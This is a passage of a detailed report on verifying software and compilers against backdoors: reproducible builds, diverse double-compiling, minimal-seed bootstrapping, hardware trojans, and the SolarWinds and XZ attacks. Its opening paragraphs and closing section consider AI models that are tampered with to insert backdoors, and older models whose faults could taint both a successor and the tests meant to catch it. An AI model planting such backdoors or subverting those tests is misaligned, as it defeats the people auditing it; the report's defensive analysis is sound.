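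The independence of a compiler written by an AI model would depend on what it was checking. Suppose someone put a backdoor into GCC years ago and it now exists only in GCC's executables. A model trained on published source code would never have seen the backdoor and could hardly reproduce it bit for bit. The new compiler might still acquire the backdoor if it were compiled with a backdoored GCC, so the auditor would need to build it with something unrelated to GCC. She could also read its source, which would be easier if she had asked for a small, simple compiler.

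If the same model also wrote part of the suspect compiler or its build tools, however, anyone who tampered with the model could have influenced both sides of the comparison. Asking the model for ten compilers would not solve this. If there is a 30 percent chance that the model has been made to insert the same backdoor every time, a suspect that passes the test still has about a 1 in 330 chance of being corrupt, whether it passes once or ten times. Ten compilers from unrelated teams, each with the same 30 percent chance of carrying the backdoor, would reduce that to less than 1 in 10 million. Compilers from a single model can still catch accidental errors, although they may make the same mistakes in the same places, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

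## Reproducible builds: many parties rebuild and compare

Wheeler's GCC experiment failed at first for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. DDC can produce a match only if honest builds are identical bit for bit, and most aren't. Since about 2014, a group of programmers, many from the Linux distribution Debian, has been removing the causes of these differences one at a time.

Levsen (2026) quotes the group's definition in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk he gave to Debian developers in Hamburg in May. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the files it is meant to produce. Whoever writes or distributes a program decides which features of the environment have to be the same, and the compiler is nearly always one of them.

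Most people install executables that someone else compiled, even when the source code is public. If the build is reproducible, they can compile the source again on another machine, or find someone who has, and compare the result with the published executable. If the files match, they no longer need to trust the original build machine or its operator, as André Arko and Amean Asad point out in *Kettle* (2026). The regeneration check gives the same kind of evidence about a compiler. Reproducible builds extend that check to any program and let many people carry it out.

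### Why the same source gives different files

A file name was enough to make Cox's rebuild of Thompson's compiler differ, and he lists the current time, directory and user name as other common inputs that nobody wants. These are the main kinds, with the usual remedies:

| What varies | How it gets into the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | C replaces `__DATE__` with the day of compilation, and archives record when each file last changed | Use a fixed date that comes with the source |
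| Place | Compilers store file and directory names to help with debugging | Build in a fixed directory, or have the compiler substitute a fixed name |
| Order | The operating system lists the files in a directory in no guaranteed order, and the linker may join them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Language and region | Sorting rules, date formats and time zones follow the builder's settings | Use one neutral setting for everyone |
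| Chance | A compiler may use random numbers to invent unique internal names | Fix the random seed, the number that determines the rest |
| Machine | A program may record the version of the operating system that compiled it | Leave it out |

Sorting a list helps only if everyone sorts by the same rules. One common setting puts "Zebra" before "apple" because capital letters have lower ASCII numbers, while another puts "apple" first.

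Levsen's slide of common causes of unreproducible builds lists "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice and "all the rest", with a remark that there might be backdoors somewhere in there. The proportions depend on the software. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale* (2025), a study of the Nix distribution by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, attributes about 15 percent of failures to embedded build dates. Earlier research cited in *No Snake Oil* (2026) found that timestamps inside archives were the dominant cause on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

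The remedy for dates is a convention that any build tool can follow. Whoever starts the build sets a variable named `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, for example:

```
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1777593600
```

The number counts seconds from the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and this one stands for midnight at the start of 1 May 2026. A tool that supports the variable writes this date wherever it would otherwise write the current time. Debian takes the number from the latest entry in the package's change log, so everyone with the source gets the same one. The tool must also convert the number in UTC, because otherwise a build in New York would show 30 April and one in Tokyo 1 May. For tools that ignore the variable, the project has the program strip-nondeterminism, which removes certain kinds of variation from the finished files.

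To find the remaining causes, developers build a package twice under deliberately different conditions. One of their tools, disorderfs, scrambles the order in which the system lists files. If the results differ, they run diffoscope, which unpacks any archives inside the two files and shows in readable form where the contents differ. Diffoscope would probably have shortened Wheeler's search for the two defects in tcc. On his page, Wheeler suggests a simpler test, compiling the same file twice with the same compiler and comparing the results. This catches random behavior, but not dependence on the directory or the user's name, since neither changes between runs.

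Diffoscope doesn't always show why two builds differ. Many Linux executables contain an identifier computed from their contents, including debugging information that Debian later moves to a separate package. If the debugging information differs between builds, the identifier in the main package differs too, but Debian doesn't yet automatically compare the packages that hold the debugging information. In *Re*, a follow-up message to Debian developers, Gevers (2026) concedes that the reports are "not ideal" in these cases.

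### Accepting files that differ harmlessly

Some researchers accept builds that are not bit-for-bit identical. *They don't care about this* (2026) distinguishes bit-by-bit reproducibility from semantic reproducibility, which requires only that the two executables behave identically. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so practical tools use a list of rules to remove differences known to be harmless, such as dates in an archive, and compare what is left.

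This makes a large difference on PyPI. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises *No Snake Oil*, in which Jens Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases. Two automatic rebuilders, macaron and oss-rebuild, produced files identical to the published ones in only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of rebuilds. The researchers' own tool, daleq4py, which applies such rules, found the files equivalent in 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source.

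The drawback is that users must now trust the rules. If a rule discards something that can affect how a program runs, an attacker can hide a change there. The rules are also code that someone has to review and compile, and they depend on a judgement about what matters, which a bit-for-bit comparison does not. If a package fails that comparison only because of a date in its archive, accepting the weaker result seems better than having no check, provided that users can see which standard the package met.

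### Rebuilding what users install

Debian runs two kinds of test, and only one can expose a compromised build server. The older kind, a stress test, builds each package twice with varied settings and compares the results. This shows whether the package could be reproducible, but it doesn't check the file that Debian sends to users, so an attacker could have altered that file without affecting the test.

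The newer service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to recreate the actual files. When Debian's official machines build a package, they save a `.buildinfo` file that lists the exact version of every package installed at the time. A program called rebuilderd, which Arch Linux and Fedora can also use, manages the rest:

1. It finds a package on Debian's servers and fetches the matching `.buildinfo` file.
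2. It has other programs install the listed versions, including the compiler, in an isolated environment.
3. It builds the package from source there.
4. It compares the result with Debian's file, bit for bit.

Gevers writes that this test checks what matters to users, whether anyone can reproduce the files they have. He notes that some people call it easy because it copies the official conditions instead of varying them. In its May report, Reproducible Builds (2026) calls the distinction essential because no other use of the technique can show whether a build system is compromised.

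The stress test had also made some packages look more reproducible than they were. In the same month Vagrant Cascadian restored two kinds of optimisation that the test had switched off for GCC, "to avoid giving a false sense of reproducibility". One of them, profile-guided optimisation, runs the new program, measures which parts do the most work, and uses the measurements to compile it again. The measurements can vary between runs, so the executable can too.

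A confirmed package may also stop reproducing later. Arch's rebuilder reported the search program `grep` as reproducible, but a user who rebuilt it got a different file because the build had fetched translations from the internet, and they had since changed. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), Denise Nanni and colleagues measured how often this happens on F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. F-Droid had confirmed 18,904 app versions as reproducible since 2018. The researchers could still build 83 percent of them, and 94 percent of those matched, so only about 78 percent could still be confirmed. Most of the rest failed because some component needed for the build was no longer available.

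### How many rebuilders must agree

A single rebuilder gives users a second party to trust. Levsen asked his audience to set up more rebuilders, saying "do you really want to put all your trust in me???"

In *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (November 2025), the programmer kpcyrd, who also wrote rebuilderd, announced a tool that lets Debian users list n rebuilders and require at least k of them to confirm a package. The tool intercepts each download and asks the rebuilders for signed statements that they built the same file. If fewer than k confirm it, the installation fails.

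An attacker who alters a package on Debian's build server, or sends an altered version to a single victim, must also control k of the user's rebuilders to get it past the rule. An attacker who wants to stop the user from installing an honest package, such as a security fix, must keep n − k + 1 of the rebuilders from confirming it. If the user requires all five of five rebuilders to agree, one offline rebuilder is enough to block the installation.

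The following table assumes five rebuilders. Each has a 5 percent chance of being controlled by the attacker, which matters if the package is altered, and a 10 percent chance of failing to confirm an honest package because of a fault or delay. All these chances are independent.

| Confirmations required | Chance that an altered package passes | Chance that an honest package fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 percent | 0.001 percent |
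| 2 | 2.3 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 3 | 0.12 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 4 | 0.003 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 | 0.00003 percent | 41 percent |

Three of five looks like a reasonable choice here, but the whole table depends on the rebuilders being independent. The repro-threshold documentation requires the user to assume that no group of the chosen rebuilders large enough to meet the threshold will collude. That assumption is hard to check. In *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released*, a Reproducible Builds posting about a related tool, kpcyrd explains why that tool doesn't report how many parties reproduced a package. A user might configure three addresses, two of which belong to reproduce.debian.net, and the tool has no reliable way to detect that only two parties operate them.

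The tool also has a list of packages to "blindly trust", which it installs without confirmation because a complete system still needs them. kpcyrd's announcement gives the Linux kernel as an example. The kernel controls everything else on the machine, so an attacker who could alter it would not need to alter a package that the rule protects. An exception for a game would matter much less, although each counts as one package in the statistics.

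Nix users are getting Lila, a system that lets anyone contribute build results (Malka and Engelen, 2026). A builder's computer signs the hash of each file it produces and sends the signed hash to a central server, which had collected more than 150,000 reports when Malka and Engelen wrote. Because builders sign with their own keys, the server can't forge a report in their name, though it could leave one out. Malka and Engelen accept the central server as a first step, since independent servers would have to agree on what they had received.

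### How much software reproduces in 2026

The share depends very much on who does the original building:

| Collection | Date | Share that reproduces bit for bit |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, files on its servers | 9 May 2026 | 97.2 percent |
| Debian's next release, stress test | 31 May 2026 | 95.2 percent |
| Debian's current release, files on its servers | 9 May 2026 | 95.6 percent |
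| Security updates to Debian's current release | 9 May 2026 | 82.7 percent |
| Nix packages | 2024 | Up to 93 percent |
| Android apps in the IzzyOnDroid collection | June 2026 | 66.7 percent |
| Popular PyPI releases | July 2026 | 15.4 or 19.1 percent, depending on the tool |
| Docker images built from public GitHub projects | February 2026 | 2.7 percent |

The Debian figures are for ordinary 64-bit PCs. Levsen gave the figures for the files on Debian's servers, and the stress-test figure, 35,675 of 37,469 source packages, comes from the Reproducible Builds test site. Security updates have the lowest reproducibility rate of the four. They are few, and only 15 source packages fail, but users are under the most pressure to install these updates quickly.

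Oreofe Solarin tried 2,000 GitHub projects with instructions for making a Docker image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Only 56 percent produced an image, according to the February report from Reproducible Builds (2026). The 2.7 percent in the last row is a share of those, so the share of all 2,000 projects is lower. Changing how the images were put together raised the 2.7 percent to about 21 percent.

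Debian and Nix build all their packages on their own machines from recorded instructions. On PyPI and GitHub, developers build however they like and don't have to record how. Central control does not guarantee reproducibility. Nix has recorded its build environments in great detail from the start, but its reproducibility rate in the 2025 study was as low as 69 percent for the earliest packages, from 2017.

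Debian's rate will probably rise further because its rules have changed. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* on 10 May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them, along with packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Older unreproducible packages may stay for now, and maintainers can request exceptions. Levsen thinks the last few percent are a political problem, not a technical one.

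This report has no comparable percentages for Arch and Fedora. Arch had a fully reproducible minimal system image about two years before Debian's development version did, in June 2026. The Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous use, adopted reproducible builds in 2013, before any of these distributions. Several of its developers build each release separately and compare the results before publishing it, so the check happens even if no user repeats it.

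### How many people check

A few parties now check whether the executables that distributions ship match their source, though Russ Cox wrote in 2023 that "approximately no one" did. Levsen counted about five rebuilderd installations for Arch, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. Arch and Debian users therefore have barely enough rebuilders to require confirmation from three out of five, if the operators are all independent, and Fedora users cannot require two confirmations.

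Users benefit only if their own software acts on the results. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds alone bring end users nothing, and become useful once independent verifiers exist and package managers warn about or block files that fail verification. For Debian, the program that blocks such files is still labelled "very experimental". The Arch version doesn't exist yet, although an older tool offers something similar. Android users are slightly better off because one app store program, Neo Store, has a setting to accept only reproducible apps, according to the June report from Reproducible Builds (2026). The number of people who use any of these settings is unknown and probably small.

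Other people's checks can still protect a user who does none. If a rebuilder reports that Debian's `login` package doesn't match its source, developers will investigate, and everyone benefits. But the user may have installed the package by then. The protection also depends on someone reading the report. With 512 source packages failing in Debian's next release, one more failure won't stand out, which is a good reason for the new rule against packages that stop reproducing.

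### Two attacks on released software

Malka and Engelen cite the SolarWinds and XZ attacks together as examples of the risk of trusting unverified files, but rebuilding would have had very different results against the two attacks.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. In 2020 attackers had malware running on the machine that built Orion. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, published an analysis of the malware in January 2021 and named it SUNSPOT. SUNSPOT waited for Microsoft's build program to start compiling Orion, replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. Before replacing the file, it checked that the original was the version it expected, since a mismatch might have made the build fail and alerted the developers. Thompson's counter addressed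 the same concern about fragile triggers.

The developers' stored source code remained clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the backdoor. SolarWinds signed the finished program with its own key, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. A signature only identifies who released a file, whereas rebuilding verifies "what was built, not just who built it" (Malka and Engelen). Anyone who compiled the clean source on an uninfected machine would have got a program without the backdoor. If Orion's build had been reproducible, the mismatch between that program and the signed one would have been obvious.

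However, Orion's source code is secret, so customers could not have done this. SolarWinds could have done it or let an outside firm do it. The second machine would have needed separate administrators and network access, because if the attackers had infected both machines, the two builds would have matched.

XZ Utils is a free package for compressing files that most Linux systems include. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work and became a maintainer, then released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a backdoor in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins to a test machine took half a second too long, and published his analysis on 29 March.

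The attacker had hidden the backdoor's machine code in two files that looked like test data for the compression program. Those files were in the project's public Git repository but did nothing by themselves. The few lines of script that unpacked them and added their contents to the program were only in the release archives, the source bundles that distributions download. The script acted only when it detected an x86-64 Linux system and a Debian or RPM package build.

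A Debian rebuilder of XZ would have started from the same release archive, with the same tools on the same kind of machine, so the script would have produced the same library with the same backdoor. All five confirmations would have arrived and been correct, since the executable did correspond to the source Debian had. The repro-threshold documentation gives XZ as its example of what the method can't fix.

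Malka has argued in a separate paper that reproducible builds could have detected the XZ attack. One way is to build the program from both the archive and the Git repository and compare the results. If the build is reproducible and the archive adds nothing that affects the output, the two libraries should be identical. With XZ 5.6.1, they would have differed because the Git version would have lacked the backdoor.

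Comparing a source archive with its repository is hard because many legitimate archives also differ from the repository. They contain generated files that save the user some work, and the XZ script was hidden among such files. In response to the attack, kpcyrd built whatsrc.org, an index of source archives. Reproducible Builds (2024) reported that by May 2024 the index had shown that several Linux distributions used the same archive for version 5.9 of zsh, a command-line program, and that this archive did not match the project's Git repository. Nobody has suggested that anything was wrong with zsh, but the agreement between distributions proved only that they had all downloaded the same file.

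It is also often unclear which commit a release came from. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool by Yan Li and colleagues that searches a project's history for the closest match to a released archive. For 2,984 popular Python packages, the usual method of looking for the version's label worked in about 85 percent of cases. Auditing the rest would have meant reviewing more than 10.3 million changes, which the tool reduced to under 65,000. Matching releases to commits would not stop a maintainer who put the whole attack in the repository. Jia Tan had write access and presumably kept the script out because other developers might have read it there.

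### When every rebuilder uses the same compiler

If five rebuilders compile the clean source of `login` with copies of Thompson's backdoored compiler, each gets a program that accepts "codenih" as a password. The five hashes match one another and the hash of the distributor's file. The build is reproducible by the definition Levsen quotes, because the compiler is part of the environment that everyone has to copy. The chance that the altered package passes rises to 100 percent in every row of the table of thresholds.

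Recording the build environment accurately makes rebuilders more likely to reproduce a compiler backdoor. Debian's `.buildinfo` file lists the exact version of GCC, and the rebuilder installs that version from Debian's archive. If that copy contains a backdoor, the rebuilder runs the same backdoor, along with the same linker and libraries. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki, whose work the June report summarises, write that reproducible builds "may reproduce unintended or compromised builds without detection".

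One proposal is to record which files a build actually reads, so that outsiders can check the process without repeating it. Arko and Asad want the builder to work inside a protected part of the processor, which signs a record of the source, the tools and the result. Both would have made SUNSPOT's attack harder, since a swapped source file should leave a trace. Neither can show whether the compiler has a backdoor, because the record only identifies the compiler's executable. If GCC has one, the record will still be accurate, because this GCC did compile the program.

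Rebuilders can't check ordinary packages by using different compilers, because even two clean compilers produce different files, so the check has to begin with the compiler. If Debian's GCC passes DDC, rebuilders can use it for the other packages, and their results are then much stronger evidence. DDC cannbe applied to each of Debian's 37,000 source packages, since most are not compilers, but one sound result for GCC and its companions would support all the packages that they built.

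Conversely, DDC needs a compiler whose build is reproducible. An auditor who wanted to test the GCC that Debian ships would first have to deal with the profile-guided optimisation that Cascadian put back into the stress test, perhaps by reusing the measurements from the original build. She would then need to make sure that nobody had tampered with those measurements.

The Go developers have come closest to joining the two methods. Since version 1.21, released in 2023, the Go toolchain has depended only on its own source code, as Cox explained in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*. Building the Linux version on a Windows machine produces the same bits. So does starting from a different Go compiler, because the build uses the old compiler to compile the new one, which then compiles itself. The team published programs that let anyone repeat the process. Cox mentions in *Running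 the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* that the team used them to verify one version of the Go toolchain in Ubuntu, another Linux distribution, without running Ubuntu.

Anyone who repeats this build from two unrelated compilers is in effect performing DDC. If both compilers are earlier Go releases, they share ancestors, so a match is weaker evidence. Starting from Go 1.4 doesn't remove this dependence either, because Go 1.4 is built with a C compiler, which on most Linux machines is the distribution's copy of GCC.

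## Starting from less: small seeds and the hardware underneath

An older GCC compiled the distribution's copy, and a still older one compiled that. Every distribution has to end this chain somewhere by accepting some executables that it hasn't built from source, which are called its binary seed. *BOOTSTRAP*, a file in the source package of GNU Mes, compares the usual practice to the yogurt recipe "add yogurt to milk".

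Guix used to start from a seed of about 250 MB, made up of a shell, the basic Unix commands, GCC, the linker, the C library and the Scheme interpreter Guile. Its developers call a seed that size next to impossible to audit, and estimate that a traditional distribution's is about 550 MB. Guix had built its own seed reproducibly, but *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) acknowledges that the files were still opaque. Rebuilding them with an earlier Guix is a regeneration check, which a self-copying backdoor passes.

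Bootstrappable Builds' *Reduced binary seed bootstrap* describes the goal of building everything else from a seed small enough for people to read as if it were source code.

### From a few hundred bytes to GCC

Guix's developers announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) that a graph of more than 22,000 packages now started from a 357-byte program. The program, hex0, only skips comments and converts each pair of hexadecimal digits into the byte it stands for. The digits `58`, for example, become the byte that makes an x86 processor fetch a value from its stack.

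The source code of hex0 is the same 357 bytes typed out as 714 digits, with a comment beside each instruction. It is easier to check than Goerigk and Langmaack's 74 bytes of compiled Lisp, because no compiler has rearranged anything and a reader can look up each instruction in the processor's manual.

She can also turn the text into a program without hex0, using two ordinary Unix commands, one to delete the comments and one to convert the digits. *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, a reviewer's notes on a related project, describes a more unusual check. The reviewer generated a program in Brainfuck, a joke language with eight commands, ran it on the source of hex0, and got a file identical to hex0. To corrupt this step, an attacker would have to corrupt every tool that can convert digits to bytes.

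The size of the seed depends on the version. Orians's *stage0-posix*, the project that supplies these first programs, now starts from 256 bytes.

Writing hex0 code is tedious, mainly because the programmer has to count how many bytes each jump skips. The next few programs take over such chores one at a time. Here is a jump out of a loop in four successive languages, taken from the documentation of live-bootstrap, which builds a complete Linux system from such seeds:

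```
74 14                      hex0
0F84 %b                    hex1
74 !loop_options_done      hex2
je %loop_options_done      M0
```

In hex0, the programmer has worked out that the jump target is 20 bytes ahead, or 14 in hexadecimal. The hex1 program calculates the distance to a place marked with a single letter, and hex2 does the same for labels of any length. M0 is a simple assembler, so the programmer can also write the name `je` instead of the instruction's number.

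After that the chain reaches C. These are the main steps that Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues list in *parts.rst*, live-bootstrap's description of its build:

| Program | What it is | Which program translates it |
|---|---|---|
| cc_x86 | A compiler for a small part of C, written in M0 | M0 |
| M2-Planet | A compiler for a larger part of C, written in the small part | cc_x86 |
| Mes | A Scheme interpreter in about 5,000 lines of simple C | M2-Planet |
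| MesCC | A C compiler written in Scheme | Mes runs it directly |
| tcc 0.9.26 | A small C compiler, with 27 patches | MesCC |
| tcc 0.9.27 | The next release, unmodified | tcc 0.9.26 |
| GCC 4.0.4 | An old GCC, with only its C compiler | tcc 0.9.27 |
| GCC 4.7.4 | The last GCC written in C, now also compiling C++ | GCC 4.0.4 |
| GCC 10.4 | A GCC written in C++ | GCC 4.7.4 |

GCC 10.4 then compiles GCC 13. Guix takes a slightly different route, through GCC 2.95.3 to GCC 4.9.4. Each program in the chain is at most a modest step beyond the one before it, and none was built by a compiler of unknown origin. A backdoor in today's GCC executables therefore can't get into the result unless something else on the machine puts it there.

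### Source code that nobody wrote

The table leaves out most of the work. Many source packages contain files that another program generated, and the XZ attacker hid his script among files like these. A reviewer can't treat a generated file as source, because an attacker could have altered it without changing the text it supposedly came from.

Askayo and colleagues therefore delete generated files wherever they can and regenerate them, which often requires the program they are trying to build. They go through seven versions of Perl, from 5.000 to 5.32.1, and eight of Python. The first Python can't run some of the scripts that generate parts of Python, so they rewrote those scripts in C.

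Compiler developers can make this harder without meaning to. GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build it since version 4.8, released in 2013, and the GNU C library has needed Python since 2018. RISC-V is a worse problem because GCC 2.95.3, a stepping stone on x86, doesn't support it, and Guix reports that the first GCC that does already requires C++. Ekaitz Zarraga had to add RISC-V support to an older GCC so that the chain could use it.

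### What the 357 bytes leave out

Guix's figure is accurate, but it counts only the seed from which the packages descend. Guix's developers say in the same announcement that a Guile executable of about 25 MiB also drives the first builds. It is a tenth the size of the old seed and some 73,000 times the size of hex0. A corrupted Guile could alter the files it handles, so anyone who relies on Guix's chain also relies on that executable. The developers were working to remove it, and they named the Linux kernel as another open question.

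Live-bootstrap goes further on the kernel. By default it starts with a tiny boot program that compiles and runs a small kernel, both written in hex0 code. That kernel runs the builds up to tcc, which compiles Fiwix, a much simpler relative of Linux. Fiwix runs the builds until Linux 4.14 can take over. But somebody still has to use a working computer to put the source files on a disk in the right form, which *live-bootstrap* calls "a currently unsolved problem".

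Starting from a small seed also doesn't shorten the source code. A reader can check hex0 in an afternoon and Mes in perhaps a few weeks, but GCC has millions of lines, and the chain would compile a backdoor in the source of GCC 4.7.4 like any other code.

### A starting point with many authors

Laurent Huberdeau, a master's student at the Université de Montréal, proposed the POSIX shell as a different seed in his thesis, *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, which he shared with the bootstrapping community in January 2026. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, and POSIX is the standard that most Unix shells follow. Almost every Unix computer already has one, and separate groups have written several, including bash, ksh, dash and zsh.

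Huberdeau's compiler, pnut, is a C program that translates C into shell scripts. It can translate itself, and the result is a C compiler in the form of a readable script, `pnut-sh.sh`. The developers of *Pnut* give these steps from the script to tcc:

1. The shell runs `pnut-sh.sh` to translate a second compiler, pnut-exe, from C into another script.
2. The shell runs that script on the same C code, which gives an executable version of pnut-exe. This is much faster than a script.
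3. The executable compiles a few basic tools, and then tcc.
4. Tcc recompiles itself a few times.

The seed is a script, so its size matters less than whether people can read it. The version in udem-dlteam's *pnut-1.1* has 6,133 lines. Before releasing version 1.0, which was slightly longer, the team compared every line with the original C code. This took about ten hours, or roughly ten lines a minute, which is a realistic amount of time for a check that any organisation could repeat.

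The script still needs an executable to run it. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (January 2026), a developer using the name aggi objected that starting from a shell was circular, because every POSIX shell he knew of was written in C and built with a C compiler. Huberdeau replied that there are so many independently developed shells that one can run the same build with each and compare the results, as in DDC. He added that the auditor will probably use a shell to run the trusted compiler, and so must trust one either way.

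His reply deals well with the people who wrote the shells, but less well with the compiler that built them. GCC may have compiled every shell on an ordinary Linux machine, so a backdoor in GCC could in principle have gone into all of them. The backdoor would matter here only if it had a trigger for pnut, which Huberdeau first presented publicly in 2024. As with the second compiler in DDC, an auditor can guard against this by choosing a shell executable from well before that date, or an old machine with a different kind of processor, at least for the steps that produce scripts.

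On a forum for Nix users, readers discussing Huberdeau's earlier paper, *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell*, compared the idea with Mes. One thought Mes might be just as good, because Scheme also has many implementations and a reviewer can read the source of Mes directly instead of a translation. But he wasn't sure MesCC works in practice with any interpreter except its own. If it doesn't, he wrote, pnut is an improvement.

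Sources differ on how far pnut reaches. According to the thesis abstract, the chain runs all the way to GCC. In February 2026, Huberdeau (2026) wrote to the Reproducible Builds mailing list that pnut could now build tcc and that he was packaging the process so that others could repeat it. The project's page still describes the extension of its script to tcc and GCC as ongoing. Pnut works only on x86 so far. *Pnut everywhere*, a grant description from NLnet, the foundation that funds the work, lists ARM and RISC-V as the next goal.

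Huberdeau briefly mentioned the most interesting result in the January discussion: Pnut reproduces, byte for byte, the tcc executable that live-bootstrap builds. Live-bootstrap starts from a few hundred bytes of machine code, while Pnut starts from a shell. If others confirm this, an attacker would have had to corrupt both routes in the same way to compromise that tcc unnoticed.

### Languages that keep a way back

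Developers of newer languages can avoid much of this work by preserving a way to build the current compiler from an old one. Go can still be built starting from Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C, with only a few releases in between. According to the Go project's installation instructions, Go 1.4 can build any release up to 1.19, so a user can build 1.17 with 1.4, then 1.20, 1.22 and 1.24 in turn.

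Rust has a longer route because compiling version 1.95 requires 1.94, which requires 1.93, and so on (Cascadian, 2026, *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*). Mrustc, a separate Rust compiler written in C++, can build version 1.54, which leaves 41 more compilations to reach 1.95. A newer version of mrustc can build 1.90, which leaves five.

Such a chain doesn't stop a backdoor by itself. If the Go 1.20 executable contained one, it could pass it to Go 1.22, just as a compiler that builds itself would. But anyone who doubts the current executables can throw them all away and start again from C. They must still trust the C compiler that builds Go 1.4. A corrupted GCC that recognised the source of Go 1.4 could insert a backdoor designed to survive into later releases, and every user who started from a copy of that GCC would get the same result. Users can reduce this risk by starting from a C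 compiler that descends from hex0.

### Firmware and chips

The firmware sits below the kernel. It is a program stored on the computer's main board that runs first and loads everything else, and live-bootstrap's boot program can't start without it. Open-source replacements such as coreboot exist for some machines, but most users run whatever the manufacturer supplied, usually without the source code. The processor sits below the firmware and is hardware, so it has no executable to rebuild.

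Someone at a chip factory could tamper with a processor in ways that are very hard to see. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), by Georg Becker and colleagues, shows how to do this by changing dopants, the traces of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to determine how each transistor conducts. Changing the dopants in a few transistors fixes their output at a constant value without adding or moving any wires. Becker and colleagues applied this to the published design of Intel's random number generator, though they did not make an altered chip. Numbers that should have had 128 unpredictable bits would have only 32, or about four billion possibilities, which an attacker can search quickly. The team calculated that the altered generator would still pass its built-in self-test, and its output passed the standard statistical tests for randomness.

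For *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan made a chip with a backdoor. They added a tiny circuit to an open-source processor after its design was complete, as a factory could. The circuit collects a little electric charge each time a nearby wire switches on or off. Normally the charge leaks away, but if a program makes the wire switch often enough in a short time, the charge builds up and flips the bit that records whether the program has the administrator's powers. None of the ordinary programs they ran on the chip set it off. Like Thompson's trigger, this one is a condition that testers are unlikely to meet by accident, but the circuit doesn't copy itself, so the factory has to put it into each chip.

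DDC is hard to apply to chips because even untampered chips from the same production line always differ, with dopant atoms landing in slightly different places. An inspector has to decide which differences matter, just as comparing Python packages requires rules for discarding harmless differences. Becker's attack uses a kind of difference that inspectors had ignored. Inspection can also destroy the chip, and finding no tampering in one chip is little evidence that the next is clean.

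Better microscopes help with part of this. Mirko Holler and colleagues (*Nature*, 2017) used X-rays to image the wiring inside an Intel processor in three dimensions, with details down to about 15 nanometres. But they imaged only a tiny piece of it, and X-rays show metal wires much better than dopants. Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues (2014) found that an electron microscope could reveal dopant changes like Becker's, but only after removing the layers above the transistors. Both methods need a laboratory and a reference for what the chip should look like.

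Another response is to run the processor on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip full of general-purpose logic blocks whose connections the owner sets by loading a file. When she loads a processor's design, the FPGA behaves as that processor. This makes the processor harder for the factory to target, because the factory can't know which block will hold the administrator bit, and the owner can move the bit by generating a new file. Because the file is data, two people can each build it and compare the results bit for bit.

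Gabriel Somlo of Carnegie Mellon University built a whole computer this way and described it in *Toward a Trustable, Self-Hosting Computer System* (2020). It is a 64-bit RISC-V machine on an FPGA that runs Linux and was built with only free design tools. It can compile its own operating system, its compilers, and the file that defines its processor. Somlo proposes DDC to check the C compiler at the root. The machine is very slow by modern standards, and its owner still has to trust the FPGA and the other chips on the board. An attacker at the factory might find a general attack, such as one on the circuit that loads the file, but a backdoor as precise as Yang's would be much harder to place.

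### Shrinking the seed or checking it

DDC and small seeds address slightly different questions and require different kinds of work. DDC tests an executable that people already use, and one published match applies to everyone who has the same file. Once others can repeat the build exactly, the main remaining doubt is whether the two compilers share a corrupted ancestor.

A chain from hex0 largely removes that doubt, because it depends on almost no earlier binaries. Building it has taken years of work by a community that grew from two people to about a hundred by 2023, and much of the early work has to be repeated for each kind of processor. The chain produces new executables but doesn't show whether the old ones were clean, and it doesn't directly benefit Debian users.

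Small seeds and DDC work best together, with the compiler from the small seed as the trusted compiler in DDC. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) describes a similar check for OCaml. Camlboot's developers wrote a new, simple implementation of the language instead of replaying its history, used it to build the official OCaml 4.07 compiler, and found that the supplied executables matched. For a language with one main compiler, this may be the sound check that takes the least work, since a slow interpreter that works once is enough.

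An auditor who combines all these methods still has to trust something. She can trust a program because it is small enough to read, or because it is older than anything an attacker could have aimed it at. She can rely on several shells by unrelated authors instead of one, or on a file she can compare instead of a processor she can't open. Cascadian's slides list levels of trust, from running a downloaded script as administrator to building a computer from transistors, and finally to starting with only natural materials. How far to go depends on the attacker. Someone worried about criminals on a build server can stop at independent rebuilding, and only those who expect an enemy to reach the chip factory have much reason to go as far as Somlo.

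## AI systems that help build and audit their successors

An auditor who works up from hex0 to GCC can read every program in the chain as text. A large AI model is mainly a file of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read line by line. But like compilers, new models are increasingly built with the help of older ones. Existing models write much of the code for training the next model, produce some of its training data and help to test it. A fault in an older model could therefore affect both the newer model and the tests that are supposed to expose the fault.

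### The parts and their counterparts

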